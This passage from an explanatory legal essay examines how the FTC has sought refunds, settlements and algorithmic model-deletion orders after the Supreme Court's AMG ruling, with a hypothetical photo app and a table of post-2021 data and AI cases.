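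Joint suits with states can also recover money for antitrust violations. In 2020, the FTC and seven states sued Martin Shkreli and his company, Vyera, for blocking generic competition to Daraprim, a drug whose price they had raised from $17.50 to $750 a pill. After *AMG*, the states' claims still allowed the court to award money, and in January 2022 a judge ordered Shkreli to give up $64.6 million. The FTC had also wanted money for consumers in its 2019 monopolization suit against Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, but it had no state partner. That case ended in 2023 with restrictions on the company's contracts and no payment.

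### Payments by agreement

A company can agree to pay money that a court could not order it to pay under Section 13(b). Epic Games agreed to an administrative consent order for $245 million over designs that allegedly led *Fortnite* players to make unwanted purchases. Opendoor agreed to one for $62 million over its claims that people would make more by selling their homes to it than on the open market. Both orders were based on Section 5. More recently, Family Dollar agreed to pay $63 million over allegations that its registers charged more than its shelf tags, according to PYMNTS's *Family Dollar Will Pay $63 Million for Inflated Price Claims* (2026).

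These settlements are hard to reconcile with Mermin's argument to Congress that a company has little reason to pay money the agency can't win in court. They fit better with Beales's view that established companies usually settle. But the agency had some leverage, because it could threaten an administrative case followed by a Section 19 suit, and Epic was settling a separate children's privacy case at the same time. The agency has much less leverage against a company willing to litigate for years or a swindler who has already spent the money. A settlement can cover any kind of conduct, but the defendant has to agree to it.

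### The cases pending in April 2021

The outcome of a case pending when *AMG* was decided depended mostly on whether the FTC could rely on another law. Simple Health, which allegedly sold limited medical plans as full insurance, asked a court to lift the freeze on its assets after *AMG*. The Eleventh Circuit refused in 2023 because the complaint also alleged telemarketing violations, so Section 19 could support the freeze. The trial judge ordered $195 million in redress the next year. This eases one worry Beales and Slaughter shared, that judges would stop freezing money, but only for cases that involve a rule violation.

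Tucker's case had no such backup, and the Ninth Circuit reversed the whole $1.27 billion award. By then, his borrowers had already received substantial refunds. Federal prosecutors had convicted Tucker in 2017 over the same lending business and had also brought a case against U.S. Bank, which had held his companies' accounts. The FTC and the Justice Department used money from these cases and from earlier settlements with other defendants to begin mailing $505 million to about 1.2 million borrowers in September 2018. These refunds, equal to about 40 percent of the reversed award, depended on a criminal prosecution and a solvent bank, and most people cheated by a deceptive seller can't count on either.

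### Are the substitutes enough?

Someone who doubts Slaughter's warning can point to the Amazon settlement, steady refunds since 2023, and the fairness of the slower procedure. The law firm Proskauer argued after the ruling that Section 13(b) cases had often begun with an asset freeze that the defendant learned of only afterwards. That left companies with little money to defend themselves, so they usually settled early. On this view, some of the old refunds came from pressure that Congress never authorized, and a lower total is not necessarily worse.

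The objection has force for legitimate businesses in a real dispute about the law, but less for Lindsay's Virginia customers, whose claims are as good as their Maryland neighbors'. Refunds now depend on details that have little to do with how much harm a company did, such as whether it charged by subscription, sold by telephone, or did business in a state that joined the suit. The gap in refunds is widest in antitrust. In February 2026 the drug-benefit manager Express Scripts settled charges of unfair practices and unfair competition over insulin rebates. The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) describes terms that cover the company's future conduct, which the agency expects to save patients up to $7 billion over ten years, but no refunds for what patients had already paid. In the same testimony the Commission, by then under Republican leadership, repeated Ferguson's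 request to Congress.

Slaughter was therefore wrong about the total but largely right about conduct that violates only Section 5. In those cases, customers have to wait for the FTC to win an in-house case and then a Section 19 suit, unless a state, a prosecutor or the company itself provides the money.

Two pending suits against Amazon will test this on a larger scale. In the older one, the FTC, 18 states and Puerto Rico accuse Amazon of illegally maintaining a monopoly in online retail. Section 19 cannot supply refunds there because it is an antitrust case. The newer suit, which the FTC filed with 22 states on 31 August 2026, alleges that Amazon misled 1.2 million advertising customers about its online auctions and secretly inflated the prices. Amazon calls the charge of a companywide effort to deceive "patently false" (Anderson, 2026, *Federal Trade Commission and 22 states sue Amazon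 over inflated advertising prices*). The alleged overcharge is more than $20 billion (Mon, *How FTC's $20B Amazon Suit May Shake Up Ad Enforcement*), over thirteen times the Prime refunds.

The FTC (2026) described the case as about "deceptive and unfair practices", the language of Section 5. After *AMG*, Section 5 alone cannot support a refund order in this lawsuit, and ROSCA covers recurring charges, not auction prices. Unless another federal rule or statute applies, the money would have to come through the states' own laws, a settlement, or an administrative case followed by a second lawsuit under Section 19. If it comes through state law, advertisers in the other 28 states could be in the same position as Lindsay's customers in Virginia.

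## What did the loss mean for cases about data and algorithms?

On 11 August 2022, the FTC took the first step toward a rule on lax data security and "commercial surveillance", its term for almost any collection, analysis or sale of consumers' data. Slaughter, by then an ordinary commissioner again, supported the plan in a statement included with the notice in the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022). She wrote that because the FTC could no longer recover money under Section 13(b), first-time violators were "unlikely to face monetary consequences". The FTC could enforce a Section 18 rule through Section 19, and she called a financial penalty for first offenses "a particular necessity".

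Slaughter had wanted a data rule since at least September 2019 because she thought that suing companies one at a time did not deter the rest. As acting chair, she set up a rulemaking group in the agency's legal office in March 2021, four weeks before the Supreme Court decided *AMG*. The decision gave her another reason to pursue the rulemaking she had already begun to prepare for.

### The rule that never came

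In the notice, the FTC gave the example of a hacker who steals personal data from a badly secured database. An injunction can make the company improve its security, which may prevent another breach, but it doesn't remedy the harm already done. Slaughter cited the same example.

Careless security will often not meet Section 19's test of dishonesty, because a company can neglect its servers without meaning to cheat anyone. The test doesn't apply when a company breaks an FTC rule, so a rule on data security would have mattered a great deal.

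A rule would also have allowed civil penalties of up to $46,517 per violation at the time, according to EPIC's *FTC Rulemaking on Commercial Surveillance & Data Security*. The FTC also gave a reason for a rule that had little to do with *AMG*. Even when it can recover money, the amount is hard to calculate, because many data practices cause no direct financial loss and there is no accepted way to put a price on the harm.

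The two Republican commissioners, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, voted against the notice. Phillips thought that Congress, which was then considering a bipartisan privacy bill, should write national privacy rules. He also complained that the notice contained some 95 questions but didn't indicate what the agency might ban. The agency seemed open to limiting targeted advertising, for instance, though it had never brought a case alleging that such advertising is unfair. Wilson agreed with the majority that markets handle privacy badly, since people can't see what companies do with their data. She had become willing to consider an FTC rule but thought a federal law would be far better.

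Slaughter answered such doubts by saying that a rule could cover only widespread practices that were already unfair or deceptive. That is a fair defense of the agency's authority, but it would not have helped a company trying to work out from 95 questions which of its practices the FTC considered illegal.

Phillips also wrote that he would have supported a notice limited to data security, where the FTC had brought about 80 cases in 20 years. The majority included six questions on that subject. It could probably have won at least one Republican vote for a rule on data security, its own best example of harm that *AMG* had left without a remedy.

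Slaughter had written that the worst outcome would be for the FTC never to start a rulemaking and Congress never to pass a law. The FTC did start one, but it stopped taking comments on 21 November 2022 and the proposal never became a rule. The privacy bill also failed.

### Deleting the model

The FTC already had another way to take something valuable from a company that misused data. An order for algorithmic disgorgement requires the company to delete both the data and any model trained on it. Deleting only the data would let the company keep using the model, because training has already adjusted the model's internal numbers to fit the data. The FTC first issued such an order in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had deceptively collected Facebook users' data.

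Slaughter, Kopec and Batal (2021), in *Algorithms and Economic Justice*, illustrated the idea with the case of Everalbum, a photo-storage app company. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had broken its promises about when it would use facial recognition. Under a settlement announced in January 2021, the company paid nothing but had to delete the data it should not have had, along with any facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos or videos. Slaughter's message to companies was that it is "not worth it" to collect data illegally to train a model.

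Her fellow commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that the settlement made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception", according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*. He contrasted it with earlier settlements that had let Facebook and YouTube keep their algorithms. In those settlements, both from 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion, and YouTube and its owner Google paid $170 million. *AMG* would not have prevented either payment, because Facebook was paying for breaking an earlier FTC order and YouTube for violating a children's privacy law.

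*AMG* did not prevent the FTC from ordering companies to delete data and algorithms. Slaughter based that remedy on the Commission's power to order relief "reasonably tailored" to a violation, and it does not require a company to pay money. The FTC made the Everalbum order final on 6 May 2021, two weeks after the ruling.

The lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel pointed out that orders to delete data and algorithms became more attractive once refunds were harder to get. In her 2025 Jotwell review, *AI Disgorgement or AI Recalls*, the law professor Margot Kaminski suggested that Slaughter and Chopra may have been building a replacement for the tools the agency was losing. The dates only partly support her. The FTC had obtained two such orders before the ruling, although the second, in its settlement with Everalbum, came after the Supreme Court had agreed to hear the case. Most deletion orders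 came after the ruling, but several were in cases where the agency could still seek penalties.

### Could the FTC win deletion in court?

A company that settles can agree to delete its models. If it refuses and the FTC sues under Section 13(b), a judge will have to decide whether deletion counts as an "injunction". No court had ruled on model deletion when Wilf-Townsend surveyed the subject in *The Deletion Remedy* (2025).

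He thinks the FTC can still use the remedy after *AMG*. As Kaminski describes his argument, the Court ruled out orders to pay back past profits, but deletion governs what a company does from now on and involves no payment. The name "algorithmic disgorgement" is therefore misleading, and the FTC may be better off without it.

A defendant would have some arguments against a deletion order. Caprice Roberts and David Levintow, commenting on the ruling in May 2021 for the *George Washington Law Review*, expected its narrow reading of "injunction" to severely limit equitable remedies, though their example was disgorgement of profits, not deletion. Justice Breyer had distinguished preventing future harm from making up for harm already done, and an order that takes away the "fruits" of a past deception sounds like making up for past harm. Slaughter and Chopra both defended deletion in roughly those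 terms. One precedent Slaughter cited, *FTC v. Ruberoid* (1952), concerned an order the Commission itself had issued, so it offers less support in a Section 13(b) suit.

The FTC's position would be strongest where the model is still hurting people. Kaminski describes how another legal scholar, Christina Lee, distinguishes deleting a model because its training data was tainted from deleting it because its use is harmful, which is more like a product recall. A judge could easily treat a recall as an injunction, but deleting a harmless model because of how the company obtained its data years ago would be harder to justify under *AMG*. Wilf-Townsend is probably right about most of the cases the FTC has brought, since continued use of a model built on people's faces or browsing histories can prolong the original violation.

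Wilf-Townsend's main worry is that deletion can be disproportionate. The FTC's orders cover any algorithm that originated "in whole or in part" from the unlawful data, which he calls a "no bad bytes" rule. A company could therefore lose a huge model because of a tiny part of its training data. Ordinary disgorgement guards against this by requiring that the amount match the unjust gain and that the violation caused that gain. He would have courts consider how much the bad data contributed, how culpable the company was, and whether a narrower remedy would work. Kaminski objects that working out the data's contribution would bring back the valuation problems that make deletion useful.

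### A hypothetical photo app

Suppose an app promises 100,000 adult users that it will use their photos only for editing. It secretly trains a facial recognition model on the photos and makes a $3 million profit by licensing the model to other companies. In one version, each user paid $20 for the app, or $2 million in total, and in the other, the app was free. The company has never broken the FTC Act before, no specific rule or statute applies, and it is still using the photos when the FTC sues under Section 13(b).

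These invented figures give the following maximum amounts:

| Remedy | Paid app before *AMG* | Free app before *AMG* | Either app after *AMG* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | $2 million | $0 | $0 |
| Disgorgement of licensing profit | $3 million | $3 million | $0 |
| Civil penalty | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Deletion of the model | By settlement; untested in court | By settlement; untested in court | By settlement; untested in court |

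Even before 2021, users of the free app had no purchase price to get back, although the company had deceived them in the same way. The FTC could have sought the licensing profit, but many companies use data in ways that produce no separately identifiable profit. In a real case from 2017, the television maker Vizio agreed to pay the FTC and New Jersey $2.2 million, or 20 cents a set, for recording what people watched on 11 million sets.

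After *AMG*, the FTC could still bring an in-house case and then sue under Section 19. This app's maker lied, so the agency could probably meet the dishonesty test and recover the $2 million for paying customers, minus any sales that were too old. The licensing profit would be harder to reach, because Section 19 is meant to make up for consumers' losses. The free app's maker might again pay nothing.

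A Section 18 rule against this kind of deception would have changed the result for both versions, because the FTC could have sought a civil penalty for a knowing violation regardless of what users had paid. If each user counted as one violation, the 2022 maximum would have exceeded $4.6 billion. No judge would impose that much, since courts must consider a company's culpability and ability to pay, but even a tiny fraction would be a serious penalty. For free services, the rule Slaughter wanted in 2022 would have been more useful than restoring the FTC's power to seek refunds under Section 13(b).

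Deletion also works the same way whether or not the app was free. But suppose the users' photos made up only a tenth of the training data and contributed a tenth of the model's value. Proportional disgorgement would be about $300,000, while a deletion order in the FTC's usual wording would destroy the entire model. The company could train a new model without the photos, which might cost far more or far less than $300,000.

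### What companies have paid

Actual cases since *AMG* show how much depends on whether a specific statute applies:

| Case | Main law | Payment | Models deleted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WW (Kurbo), 2022 | Children's privacy | $1.5 million penalty | Yes |
| Amazon (Alexa), 2023 | Children's privacy | $25 million penalty | No, data only |
| Amazon (Ring), 2023 | Section 5 | $5.8 million for refunds | Yes |
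| Rite Aid, 2023 | Section 5 | None | Yes |
| Avast, 2024 | Section 5 | $16.5 million | Yes |
| DoNotPay, 2025 | Section 5 | $193,000 | No |
| accessiBe, 2025 | Section 5 | $1 million | No |
| Disney, 2025 | Children's privacy | $10 million penalty | No |

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act allows civil penalties for a first violation. The government did not have to show that families had lost money in its cases against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, which had collected data from children through its weight-loss app Kurbo, or Amazon, which had kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely and undermined parents' requests to delete them. The law protects children only until they turn 13, so a company can owe millions for how it uses a 12-year-old's data but no penalty for using a 13-year-old's data the same way. According to CyberScoop, two of the five cases in which the FTC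 had obtained full model deletion by July 2023 relied on this law.

Rite Aid had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system wrongly flagged customers, more often in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods. The law firm Mintz (2024) noted that this was the agency's first use of its power over unfair practices against allegedly discriminatory AI. Rite Aid agreed to delete the images and the models built from them, and to stop using facial recognition for security for five years. It paid nothing, and shoppers whom its employees had followed or accused got no compensation. *AMG* may not fully explain this. Rite Aid was in bankruptcy, and the FTC also accused it of breaking a 2010 order on data security, which could in principle have led to penalties.

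DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called a robot lawyer, and the FTC alleged it had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. AccessiBe claimed its AI tool could make any website accessible to people with disabilities. Both companies agreed to pay. So did Ring, which makes home security cameras, and Avast, which had sold its users' browsing data after promising to protect them from tracking.

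Slaughter's prediction that first-time violators were unlikely to pay was therefore too strong for companies willing to settle. These four all had paying customers, which gave negotiators an obvious starting point for setting a sum. A refund could not measure what Rite Aid's wrongly accused shoppers had lost. The group of cases is small, though, and having paying customers doesn't guarantee a payment. In January 2026 the FTC finalized an order against General Motors over the collection and sale of drivers' location and driving data. GM cannot share such data with consumer reporting agencies for five years, but it paid no money.

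The FTC may now be moving away from deletion too. On 30 March 2026, after a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, the Republican commissioner Mark Meador said that deletion remedies "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). He described the settlement as law enforcement, not an attempt to regulate privacy in advance. The Disney settlement did not require deletion either, as Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reported, but Disney had to pay $10 million. If the FTC follows Meador's view, a company like Everalbum, with adult users and no earlier order against it, might keep its model and pay nothing.
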